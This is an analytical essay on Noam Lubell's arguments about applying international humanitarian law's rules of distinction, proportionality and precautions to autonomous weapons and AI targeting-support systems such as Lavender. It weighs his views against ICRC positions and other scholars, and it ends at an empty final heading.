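# Noam Lubell on applying distinction, proportionality and precautions to autonomous weapons

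## The three targeting rules and Lubell's starting point

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack decide most questions about whom and what an armed force may attack. States wrote all three into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Noam Lubell, Professor of International Law of Armed Conflict at the University of Essex, argues that these rules already cover autonomous weapons and weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), but that detailed guidance on applying them is missing.

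Distinction limits attacks to combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 of the protocol contains the basic rule. Article 51 applies it to people and Article 52 to objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A school is normally protected, but can lose that protection if soldiers turn it into a firing position.

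Proportionality restricts attacks even on lawful targets. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders therefore have to forecast both the harm and the advantage before they attack. The rule still permits some civilian deaths. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025), which locates the rule in Article 51(5)(b), asks whether it is a double-edged sword.

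Article 57, on precautions in attack, governs how an attacker prepares and carries out a strike. A presentation from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) divides the article into seven duties. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. They must not launch a disproportionate attack, and must cancel or suspend one that turns out to be unlawful. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. When they can choose between targets of similar military value, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

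These duties apply at different points in the targeting cycle, the sequence from gathering intelligence through identifying and selecting a target to attacking it. Suppose an army is looking for an enemy ammunition store in a town. Analysts study drone footage and intercepted calls, and conclude from trucks arriving at night that a certain warehouse holds shells. Distinction depends on that conclusion, since a warehouse full of furniture would be a civilian object, and the duty to verify requires the army to check whether the conclusion is right. A commander then selects the warehouse for attack. Planners estimate how many people in the neighboring apartments the explosion might kill, weigh that against the value of depriving the enemy of shells, and choose a small bomb and an hour when the street is usually empty. If the pilot arrives to find a crowd next door that makes the expected harm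 excessive, the pilot must call off the strike.

Software can be used at any of these steps. An AI decision-support system gives people analysis or recommendations without applying force itself. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* describes how such systems may propose targets, calculate expected collateral damage or suggest a course of action. In the example, one might flag the warehouse. An autonomous weapon system might instead be a munition that circles the town and strikes any vehicle matching a stored profile of an ammunition truck.

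### Lubell's work and the public record

Lubell has worked mostly on the law of war and the use of force, and has disclaimed any expertise in the technology. Lubell held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy from 2013 to 2019, and is also a Senior Research Fellow at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, working on the legal aspects of new military technologies. The University of Essex's staff profile, *Professor Noam Lubell*, lists a 2025 grant from that laboratory for work on legal considerations in the operational use of AI-enabled systems. Much of Lubell's other research concerns proportionality. *Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) proposed that states should keep weighing a war's overall harm against its strategic objectives while the war goes on. Lubell now leads a £1.5 million project, the University of Oxford's *Cumulative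 Civilian Harm in War*, on civilian deaths that build up over many attacks. The ordinary proportionality rule misses this cumulative harm because it applies to each attack separately.

Lubell has published little on military AI. As of 6 April 2026, the University of Essex repository lists a 2018 article on decisions to go to war and a 2023 chapter, written with Katya Al Khateeb, on brain-computer interfaces for soldiers. Neither the repository nor the staff profile lists a publication from the 2025 grant. In October 2023, Lubell gave a keynote lecture in The Hague, "AI in Critical Decisions: is Human Judgment a Legal Requirement?" The conference booklet, the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), includes the title and a biography but no abstract, so it doesn't show how Lubell answered the question.

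The fullest statement of Lubell's views on targeting is the spoken evidence Lubell gave on 23 March 2023 to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). The other witnesses were Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Daragh Murray, a legal scholar at Queen Mary University of London. The transcript is headed "corrected", but it also has a notice that neither members nor witnesses had had the opportunity to correct the record. Lubell gave these answers on the spot, without the footnotes or qualifications of a legal article.

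### Whether to define autonomous weapons

The committee's chair began by asking how to define an autonomous weapon system. Lubell was not convinced that the debate needed a definition, and gave four reasons for not rushing into one:

- Most definitions would catch weapons that armed forces have used for decades, including radar-homing and anti-radiation missiles from the 1980s.
- Definitions tend to stress autonomy when the concern is AI. A land mine is arguably autonomous and has no intelligence at all, while an AI-driven weapon under human supervision can raise all the same problems.
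- Autonomy belongs to single functions. A system may perform one task by itself without being autonomous as a whole.
- The technology changes so quickly that new systems would soon fall outside any fixed wording.

Lubell preferred to draw up principles for whatever systems armed forces use, and to examine each system's characteristics function by function. Lord Browne of Ladyton objected that legislators have to start somewhere and could hardly ignore the definitions that the US Department of Defense, NATO and the ICRC had already produced. Lubell replied that those bodies did not share a starting point. He recalled that the American and British definitions had once differed so much that one government said it used certain systems under human supervision while the other, talking about the same systems, said it had none and would never use them.

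Lubell conceded that anyone drafting a treaty on a particular category of weapons would have to define the category. The case against defining autonomous weapons therefore depends partly on Lubell's separate view that existing law suffices, and a state that wants a new treaty has no reason to accept that view.

Hinds said the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the force will fall. Hinds thought this caused most of the legal and ethical concerns, and it can arise with or without AI. The definition includes mines, air defense systems on warships and active protection systems on tanks. Hinds accepted this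 breadth because the ICRC wants a wide definition to cover everything that needs regulating, and narrower ones within it for the weapons it would prohibit.

This reply answers much of Lubell's case. A definition that covers old missiles does little harm if falling within it does not make a weapon illegal. The ICRC's wording also accommodates Lubell's point about functions, since it refers to what a weapon does in selecting and attacking, and it names no technology that could go out of date. Definitions are also less scattered than they once were. The 2020 article *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* likewise treats selecting and attacking without human intervention as the key aspect of autonomy, and Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) uses much the same formula, adding the identification of targets. Lubell's strongest remaining objection is about emphasis,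 because a definition based on selecting and attacking deliberately leaves out everything earlier in the targeting cycle.

### Why AI in intelligence analysis worries Lubell

Murray gave the House of Lords committee an example of a case that such a definition can miss. AI software analyses intelligence and identifies a target, the target is added to a list for attack, and an ordinary fighter jet then strikes it. Only the identification is autonomous, and no autonomous weapon is involved. In the warehouse example, if the software mistakes furniture for shells, a careful pilot with an accurate bomb will not correct the error.

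Lubell was "just as much, if not more, concerned" about this use of AI as about autonomous weapons, because people may believe that a decision is wholly human when software has assembled all the information behind it. Lubell also had a practical reason in March 2023, which was that Britain and like-minded states seemed unlikely to rush to deploy systems that choose and kill their own targets, though other states and armed groups might. Using AI to detect and identify objects looked like the nearer danger, because police use of AI had already led to bias and other problems that armies could repeat. Two weeks later the University of Essex's *Essex expert in call for AI weapon systems guidance* (2023) repeated the warning and reported that Lubell wanted attention on the whole targeting cycle instead of on robots marching across a battlefield.

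According to Murray, part of the technical difficulty is that these systems typically work from correlations and produce a probability, for example that an object is a tank or that a person belongs to an armed group. Someone has to decide what that probability means under a legal rule that depends on context. Murray added that people also make these classifications badly.

Hinds accepted that decision-support systems could go wrong, but put them in a different legal category. They give information to a person who still selects the target and orders the attack, and under the right conditions they could improve that person's understanding of the situation. The disagreement is about how much the person is really deciding. When Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked about a human who approves an AI recommendation, Lubell asked whether the human would automatically trust the system.

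Later events have made that question more pressing. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* says that Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems used extensively in Gaza, select targets automatically, subject to "negotiable human verification". Neither would count as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person stands between the software and the strike. In April 2026, Opinio Juris wrote of Gaza and Ukraine that it was unclear whether keeping a human in the loop secures meaningful judgment about targets. By June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* was describing how AI was spreading rapidly into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

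Lubell's judgment about where problems would appear first has held up well, but that is no reason to pay less attention to autonomous weapons. Hinds told the committee in 2023 that loitering munitions, which hover over an area before diving at a target, were possibly already being used against people, and that outsiders could not tell whether they were operating autonomously. A state can regulate both those weapons and the software that feeds the targeting list.

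### The 2018 paper on decisions to go to war

Lubell's interest in intelligence analysis predates the Lords evidence. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, examined how AI might influence a government's decision to use force against another state. A separate body of law from IHL governs that decision, chiefly the United Nations Charter and the right of self-defense, and it uses the term proportionality differently. In self-defense, the response must be proportionate to defeating the attack or threat, whereas the targeting rule compares civilian harm with military advantage for a particular attack. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, thought the project with Lubell and Murray was the first on the subject. Others have since taken it up, including McCauley (2026), who argues in *Promise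 or peril* that AI decision support could change the norms and thresholds of warfare.

Deeks and colleagues expected governments to use machine learning, which finds patterns in data, to judge whether an attack was imminent. Software might detect the movement of missile launchers, estimate the likelihood of an attack, and compare the damage a state would suffer by waiting with the damage it would cause by striking needlessly. It might also help a government decide whether anything short of force would work and, if not, which target to hit. Striking a command center, for example, might stop an attack more effectively than striking a missile installation. In cyber operations, where events can move too fast for people to respond, states might let software counterattack by itself. An aggressor could exploit this by attacking through a third country's critical infrastructure, so that the victim's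 automated response damaged it and drew that country into war.

The paper describes several obstacles. Machine learning needs past examples, but there have been relatively few internationally recognized armed attacks since 1945. States also bluff, so troop movements may not signal an attack. Programmers would have to turn contested legal concepts such as necessity into precise code, and that code could contain a government's mistaken preconceptions about its rivals. After an attack, the victim might trace it to servers in another country without learning who wrote the software.

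Deeks, Lubell and Murray worried that leaders would formally make the decision to go to war but base it almost entirely on machine calculations. They did not think a government would hand the final decision to a computer. A small bias in one recommendation could feed into the next and grow. Officials might also defer to the software against their own judgment (automation bias), especially if overruling it risked an attack on their country. Other states would not be satisfied with "We went to war because the computer told us to," they wrote, but a government might be unable to give a fuller explanation if its software relied on neural networks, whose internal weighting is often invisible.

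To address these problems, they argue that governments should test systems and assess their impact before using them, involve international lawyers in the design process, decide what rates of false alarms and missed threats they can accept, and train officials to resist automation bias. Software that warns of an attack should show its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements, not just a percentage. An automated cyber defense should alert a human and do only what is needed to halt the attack, while political and military leaders decide on any wider counteroffensive. The paper deliberately leaves open how much of this the law requires and how much is policy.

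Applying any of it to targeting requires inference. The concerns about deference and accumulating error carry over readily, since an analyst looking at a flagged warehouse is in much the same position as a minister looking at a flagged troop movement. The shortage of examples matters less for recognizing tanks, which armies can photograph in large numbers. Good data is harder to find for deciding whether a person belongs to an armed group. Human analysts have often got that wrong, as Murray told the Lords, and software trained on their past decisions could reproduce the mistakes.

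## Distinction and proportionality: what a machine may lawfully be used for

Lubell's main argument is that using a system for a task is already unlawful if the system cannot do what the law requires for that task, so states don't need a new rule. The same system might still be lawful to use for a different task. The obstacle is technological, and in March 2023 Lubell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that people sometimes present technological problems as legal ones.

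Lubell treated ethical objections as a separate category. The distinction matters because each kind of objection has a different remedy. If software mistakes civilians for soldiers, engineers may be able to fix it, and until they do, the existing rules forbid armies to rely on it. Better engineering will not help if the law requires a person to make the judgment. People who think it wrong for a machine process to determine who dies will object even to a weapon that never hits the wrong person. Lubell accepted that states could validly make new law for ethical reasons, but said this would be a choice rather than the solution to a legal problem.

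### Distinguishing people

Lubell applied this argument to weapons that target people. As of 2023, he said, such systems could not recognize hostile intent. Most could not tell a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy one, or a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle from a sniper ready to shoot. Distinction protects the child as a civilian and the wounded soldier as *hors de combat* (out of the fight), since nobody may attack a combatant who has surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated. Lubell concluded that armies should not use these systems against people, and doubted that this required a new law.

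More recent accounts disagree about how far the technology has come. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, writes that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and reliably recognize gestures of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising hands. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret context, and that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender could look much the same to its sensors as one about to shoulder it and attack. But Wood supports the point about uniforms with works from 2016 and 2020, and the ICRC cites a 2015 article on surrender, so neither account is good evidence about systems built since Lubell spoke. Recognizing uniforms also would not solve Lubell's harder case, because the slumped soldier and the sniper may be wearing the same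 uniform.

Wood also disputes how much the law requires. Additional Protocol I protects soldiers whom an attacker should recognize as *hors de combat*, and attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is unconscious, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, and the law does not require the pilot to. On this view, distinction governs how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves, so a drone, like a rifle, need not be able to tell a civilian from a soldier. Whether a commander may use a drone with poor sensors depends on where the commander sends it, who is likely to be there, and what other weapons are available.

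Wood applies this reasoning to a hypothetical attack on an enemy headquarters in a city. The building usually has five to ten civilians inside, and destroying it is valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would shoot the soldiers, whose uniforms it recognizes reliably, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the drone complies with distinction because the commander directs it at the headquarters, as with the bomb. Since fewer civilians would die, the commander would be legally obliged to prefer the drone.

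One obvious objection is that the bomb kills a janitor for being near a target, while the drone selects that janitor. Wood replies that only people can carry out attacks, and that the commander has attacked a headquarters. The ICRC, however, counts an attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a specific person or object, and holds that the attack began when a human activated the weapon. By that count, the commander in Wood's example has knowingly launched several attacks that will strike civilians. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what constitutes an attack. Lubell's argument also depends on the definition, because the meaning of "the system cannot do it" changes with whether the user must ensure that the weapon distinguishes every person it shoots or only has to direct it at the right building.

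### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second is anti-personnel weapons, which are designed or used to target humans directly. The ICRC repeated both proposals in March 2026, when it reissued *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* with an executive summary. In the summary, it warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and against what.

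Lubell questioned whether predictability was the right test. An army might release a weapon that loiters over an area and searches for enemy radar signals. Nobody knows which radar it will attack, or when, or whether it will find one. If it doesn't, it destroys itself. Lubell called such a weapon unpredictable but reliable, because its user can be confident that "the only thing it can do is something lawful". Many existing rules already make it unlawful to use a weapon that could attack any target whatsoever.

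The ICRC does not object to anti-radar weapons as such. It lists military radars among the usual targets of autonomous weapons and illustrates proportionality with loitering weapons launched against radars. It expects users to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, for as long as the weapon is active and everywhere it can reach. This is close to what Lubell means by reliability. Wood likewise asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. The three differ more over machine learning. Lubell's standard might allow a weapon with an excellent test record even if nobody could explain how it selected its targets, whereas the ICRC compares using such a weapon to blind firing.

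Lubell's example also assumes that a radar signal always marks a lawful target. Airports use radar, and Wood notes that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radar stations. An enemy could also imitate the signal to divert the weapon. Distinction is also only one of the rules. If a military radar stands on the roof of an apartment building, the user has to consider the people inside, but cannot do so without knowing which radar the weapon will find. Reliability therefore depends on the area and the time as much as on the sensor. A weapon that searches for warship radars for an hour over empty sea may well meet Lubell's description, while the same weapon over a city might not.

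For similar reasons, the ICRC would restrict the autonomous weapons it would not ban to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their location, purpose or use. When soldiers requisition a civilian truck to reach the front, it is a lawful target only while they are using it for that. A weapon searching for that type of truck could instead find one full of fleeing civilians.

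People are even harder to classify, because their legal status can change within seconds and may depend on their intentions. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps civilian protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and loses that protection while doing so. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that swarms of weapons unable to recognize the wounded could strike soldiers already out of the fight and leave no survivors, which might breach the rule against denying quarter.

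Some of this supports Lubell's view that the problem is technological. Better sensors might distinguish raised hands from a raised rifle. No sensor can detect why someone is stealing a weapon, but soldiers often can't tell either, and the ICRC concedes that people already find these judgments complex. The ICRC's other reason, which has less to do with sensors, is that the user activates the weapon before knowing whom it will strike and so cannot assess that person's status. A better machine would solve this only if the law allowed the machine's identification of a target to replace the user's judgment. Even then, Hinds told the committee, the ethical objection would remain, because the weapon would remove human agency from a decision about life and death, including when the target was a legitimate combatant.

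### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Proportionality raises the question of human judgment more directly. A commander first estimates the civilian harm expected from an attack. Lubell pointed out that software already helps with this, and Murray told the committee that a system could model the likely effects of a strike from past attacks and the make-up of a building. The estimate must include reasonably foreseeable indirect harm. In the warehouse example, it might include patients in a nearby hospital who would lose electricity, as well as families in the next building.

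The commander then judges the military advantage. The ICRC says this advantage must be substantial and relatively close, and that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. The shells in the warehouse would matter more just before an enemy offensive than after the enemy had lost its guns. When several strikes serve one objective, such as disabling an air defense system, the attacker can assess each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. The ICRC insists that such an attack still be a finite event with defined limits.

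Finally, the commander weighs civilian lives against military gains. These have no common unit, so the commander cannot simply subtract one from the other. Lubell said in 2023 that this balancing was "at least for the time being, something we cannot imagine a machine doing". He saw this as another technological challenge rather than a legal problem.

Hinds objected that the law is about "processes, not just results". An attack that turns out to cause excessive civilian harm can still be lawful if the commander assessed proportionality in good faith, used the information available, and decided as a reasonable commander would have. Hinds concluded that this reasoning "cannot be outsourced". If so, even a machine that always produced the right answer would not satisfy the rule, and the obstacle would be legal after all.

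The wording of the law partly supports Hinds. Article 57 addresses several duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC reads this as requiring humans to determine whether an attack is lawful. That does not necessarily mean somebody must weigh harm against advantage at the moment of each strike, since even the ICRC accepts an assessment at activation if the user limits the weapon tightly enough to foresee the possible outcomes. Whether the law requires human judgment in every attack is still disputed.

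Lubell's own description of these systems also supports Hinds's position. Lubell told the committee that they are tools that execute functions and do not make decisions, and was uncomfortable even with saying that people delegate anything to them. If that is right, no advance in technology could let the machine decide whether the harm is acceptable, and a commander would still have to make that judgment, perhaps with the machine's help. Lubell did not draw this conclusion, but it suggests that "technological" describes the difficulty of estimating harm better than the difficulty of weighing it.

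### How precision can lead to more strikes

Lubell was also cautious about the claim that more accurate weapons protect civilians. Over the past few decades, precision weapons have reduced the harm from individual strikes, but they have also made it lawful to attack targets that armies previously had to leave alone because too many civilians would have died. People near those targets are worse off, because armies would not have attacked without the more accurate weapons.

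Some invented numbers show how this could increase the total. Suppose an army has 10 targets so valuable that 10 expected civilian deaths at each would not be excessive. It also has 30 lesser targets, where 10 deaths would be excessive but 3 would not. (The law itself sets no such figures.)

| | Strikes | Expected deaths per strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapon, valuable targets only | 10 | 10 | 100 |
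| Precise weapon, same targets | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Precise weapon, newly lawful targets | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Precise weapon, all targets | 40 | 3 | 120 |

The precise weapon saves 70 lives at the original targets, but the new strikes kill 90 people. On these figures, the new strikes would cancel out the saving by the 24th. Real armies might have fewer such targets or choose not to attack them all, and the extra strikes might shorten the war. Lubell gave no figures and presented this effect alongside a possible benefit, accepting that AI could become better than current systems at distinguishing military from civilian.

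Hinds questioned whether autonomy had much to do with precision. Satellite or laser guidance makes a weapon more accurate, and a remotely piloted aircraft can have it too. Letting a weapon choose its own target from a general profile makes the user's choice less precise. Lubell's example is therefore about accurate weapons in general, and it applies to autonomous ones only where they are more accurate. Decision-support software could have a similar effect. If it finds lawful targets faster than analysts can, an army may carry out more strikes, and total civilian deaths may rise even if every strike is proportionate.

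### Cumulative harm and strategic proportionality

All 40 strikes in the example are lawful, and the proportionality rule does not require anyone to add up the deaths. Lubell's project on cumulative civilian harm is about this gap. The researchers are looking mainly at British, American and Israeli practice and at the effects of conflict on Iraq and Gaza (University of Essex, *Tackling civilian harm during war*, 2023). According to Georgetown Law's *What We Do*, they are interviewing current and former senior decision-makers from the three countries to learn whether they consider cumulative harm even though no formal rule requires it. The team is also building a public database of state practice.

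Lubell did not mention cumulative harm to the Lords committee, so its connection with precision weapons is an inference. The project's connection with Lubell's earlier work is explicit. A grant abstract that Trea reproduces says the researchers expect to develop "strategic proportionality" as a new standard alongside existing law. Lubell and Cohen proposed that principle in 2020, and it differs from the rule for a single attack in several ways:

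| | Proportionality in attack | Strategic proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One attack | The whole conflict |
| Harm | Civilian deaths, injuries and damage expected from that attack | Overall harm, including mental harm, economic damage and effects on other countries |
| Benefit | Concrete and direct military advantage | Legitimate strategic aims |
| Timing | Before and during the attack | Throughout the conflict |
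| Who decides | Commanders and soldiers | Leaders of the warring parties |
| Status | Binding law | A proposal for what the law should be |

Lubell and Cohen illustrate the need for strategic proportionality with Israel's position on past operations in Gaza. Israel argued that it could justify the civilian casualties of each operation, and that IHL did not require it to assess the total. The law on resorting to force offers little help, because lawyers often understand it as applying only at the start of a war between states. Strategic proportionality would also apply to civil wars, and would bind armed groups as well as governments.

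Lubell and Cohen argue that states already accept such limits, citing the American withdrawal from Vietnam in 1973 and Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, when Israel had achieved almost none of its declared goals. These examples are weak support for a legal rule. Lubell and Cohen themselves say that American casualties contributed to the withdrawal from Vietnam, and Israeli military casualties to the withdrawal from Lebanon. A government can end a war because it is losing too many soldiers without believing that the law obliges it to consider harm to enemy civilians.

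The principle would also be hard to apply. Leaders would have to weigh a war's aims against all the suffering it causes, which is an even vaguer comparison than the one commanders make for a single strike, and they would be judging the worth of their own aims. In the invented example, they would have to ask whether the gains from 40 strikes justified 120 deaths and the war's other harm to civilians, and they might well decide that the gains did.

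## Precautions, human involvement and the dispute over a new treaty

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take precautions even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is proportionate. Lubell did not analyze these duties by name in the 2023 evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, but several of Lubell's concerns bear on them: where an army places the human, whether that person will trust the system automatically, errors and bias in the software that first identifies targets, and how lawyers can review software that keeps changing. Linking these concerns to particular duties is an inference.

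### Verifying a target that software proposed

Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Renato Wolf works out what this means when software proposes the targets. Wolf breaks the process into stages and argues that the duty applies at each of them:

1. People decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group.
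2. They choose how to sort members from civilians: soldiers on the spot, analysts reading files, or software with a human operator.
3. They choose the features that will mark someone as a member.
4. The software proposes a classification, and the operator accepts or rejects it.
5. The army locates the person and confirms that it has found the right one.

A soldier who meets a stranger on the battlefield usually has to decide only whether that person belongs to the enemy. When software uses phone records to classify someone who is elsewhere, the army also has to locate that person, and it can get that wrong too. For example, if it were right about membership 90% of the time and about who is in the house 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both right only about 86% of the time. Older bombing campaigns could also hit the wrong place. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed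 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building.

Wolf's main illustration is Lavender, as *+972 Magazine* described it in 2024. The accuracy of that account is disputed, and Wolf does not assume that Israel used the system as reported. According to the magazine, Lavender rated most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The signs reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. None of these signs makes anyone a lawful target. They correlate with membership of an armed group, as a uniform does, but far more weakly.

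Somebody then has to choose a cutoff. In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxies has a 90% chance of being a member, and a person who shows eight has a 70% chance. In another, 99 in 100 people who match completely are members, but only half of the real members match completely. A commander who lowers the cutoff will find more members but will also put more civilians on the list.

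A commander must do what is "feasible" to avoid this, which states generally take to mean what is practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military interests. Wolf concludes that a precaution is compulsory when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, although the comparison need not follow the same standard as proportionality. A commander therefore has to measure the error rate first. If 200 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, a slower method that halves the errors removes 100 civilians. If only 10 are wrong, it removes 5, and the law might not require the delay. If the error rate is extremely high and nobody corrects it, the attacks may be indiscriminate, and military disadvantage would not excuse them.

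Wolf also offers a way to measure the problem of automatic trust that worries Lubell. In verification, the human operator's purpose is to catch the software's mistakes, and Wolf calls the share caught the detection rate. *+972* reported that Lavender's operators checked only that the target was male, which would catch women whom the software had flagged by mistake but no civilian men. Operators will seldom have time to reconstruct how software combined hundreds of data points, but they can ask whether a proposal looks plausible or check something that the software did not consider. Israel has answered such criticism by pointing to its wider targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI. This is a good answer only if those checks catch the software's errors as well as they catch an analyst's.

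### Choosing the weapon and calling off the attack

The duty to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm could favor an autonomous weapon or count against it. Lord Fairfax suggested to the committee that such weapons might resemble self-driving cars, which people expect to be perfect even if they are already safer than human drivers. Murray thought AI could do better than people at some tasks, such as identifying a tank or responding to an incoming rocket, since it does not tire or seek revenge. Hinds replied that this argument lacks evidence, because it compares a bad human decision with a hypothetically good machine one. When Lord Grocott asked for specific cases in which autonomous weapons improve compliance with the law, Hinds could not give any. Lubell mentioned projects on identifying military objects, but a commander choosing between two weapons needs test results from conditions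 like those of the planned attack.

Commanders must judge separately whether each strike would be excessive, even when the target comes from an approved list. *+972* reported that a second Israeli program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed person reached home. A rating of how likely that person is to be a militant doesn't show who else is there, including children, so the commander needs a new estimate of the expected civilian harm for that building at that hour. With an autonomous weapon, the commander must make that estimate before activating it, for every place it might strike.

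The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest precaution to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can recall. This duty applies when it becomes apparent that a strike would be unlawful, but a commander who has lost contact with the weapon may never find out. Hinds warned that operators also cannot stop an unlawful attack if the process runs faster than they can follow. The ICRC therefore wants a person to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon, and does not accept self-deactivation as a substitute.

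This is a problem for Lubell's example of the loitering weapon that destroys itself if it finds no enemy radar, because that feature would not protect a bus that stops beside a targeted radar a minute before impact. But the ICRC's own position is somewhat flexible. Hinds accepted that air defense systems which react faster than people can are, as far as outsiders know, largely used lawfully, because armed forces limit their targets, area and time of operation. Tight limits set in advance can evidently substitute for some supervision, at least where few civilians are likely to appear.

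### What counts as human involvement

The British Ministry of Defence has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in its weapons. Lubell thought the phrase correct but wanted to know what it meant. Lubell said it might mean different things for software that identifies objects, such as SPOTTER and SQUINTER, for a commander who deploys a weapon, and for a swarm, and offered to list 20 such contexts. Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, suggested that the ministry's policy already met the witnesses' concerns. Lubell agreed that the general position was reasonable but was not convinced that officials were doing enough to work out the details, though Lubell acknowledged that much of their work was not public.

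Connecting a soldier's brain directly to a weapon may not ensure enough human involvement either. Brain-computer interfaces, the subject of "Cyborg Soldiers", Lubell's 2023 chapter with Al Khateeb, could make such a connection possible. Lubell told the committee that people in Britain and the United States were working on these interfaces, and asked whether having a human in the loop in this way would be enough.

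There is good reason to doubt this, because the connected soldier might see only what the software selects and have a fraction of a second to object. An analyst in an office with an hour and separate drone footage could catch many more mistakes, which makes the analyst's involvement worth more by Wolf's measure.

### Reviewing software that changes

Article 36 of the protocol obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A reviewer can test an artillery shell and expect others of the same type to behave the same way. Lubell asked, without proposing an answer, how this process could work for software that will change constantly after the review, "sometimes even of its own accord", and when lawyers would need to examine it again. The ICRC considers that a weapon that changes its own functioning in use may be unpredictable enough to fall under one of its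 proposed prohibitions.

Decision-support software raises an earlier problem, since it is not obviously a weapon. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a paper published in the Asser Institute's materials for the conference where Lubell gave the 2023 keynote. She thought military versions would most likely count as decision-support systems, which Article 36 arguably covers, but that the legal questions would depend on each model's design and use.

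Wolf's stages suggest that new training data, a different set of proxies or a lower cutoff could each trigger a new review, because each can change how many civilians the software flags, even if the program's name and screen stay the same. A legal opinion on last year's version would then be little help in judging this year's error rate.

### Whether the law requires human judgment

This was the question in the title of Lubell's 2023 keynote. Article 57 refers to people who plan or decide upon an attack, but does not specify how much of the reasoning they may leave to a machine.

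Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find no explicit rule in IHL that requires meaningful human control. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions without direct human oversight, perhaps better than soldiers do. They still object because a weapon that attacks everyone who fits its target profile removes the choice to spare a lawful target. IHL permits soldiers to kill such targets but never obliges them to, and soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy they caught naked and defenseless. Without that choice, armies that now use only some of the force the law allows could end up using all of it.

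In the earlier example of the 40 strikes, this means that an army may attack the 30 newly lawful targets, but a machine always would. The argument is less convincing for weapons with narrow tasks. A commander who sends one drone against one headquarters has already chosen to attack, and an ordinary missile has no capacity for mercy after launch either. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. Designers might also program restraint into a weapon, although the two scholars see few signs that states plan to do so.

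One of the two ways they consider to find a legal basis for human control in existing law is the Martens clause, treaty language more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. But states may reject a duty derived from such a general principle, as they largely did when the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities inferred a duty to use the least harmful means against lawful targets. Military lawyers could also argue in the same way from the principle of military necessity, for example to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets.

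Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law offers a stronger basis for requiring human control. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, commented that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgment raise difficult questions about the right to life. It advised states not to use them until they had established that such use was lawful. IHL normally takes priority over human rights law on the battlefield because it is more specific. But Shany and Shereshevsky argue that since IHL does not address human control, human rights law could fill that gap without contradicting it. They concede that states may not accept this, and that the committee raised the questions without answering them. On balance, they would prefer new rules written for the purpose.

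Their analysis supports Lubell's view that existing IHL does not ban these weapons as such and that the deepest objection to them is ethical. It also exposes a problem with the guidance he wants, which would spell out the human involvement that existing law requires. If the law contains no clear requirement, experts cannot clarify it, and states will have to decide whether to create one.

### Detailed guidance or new law

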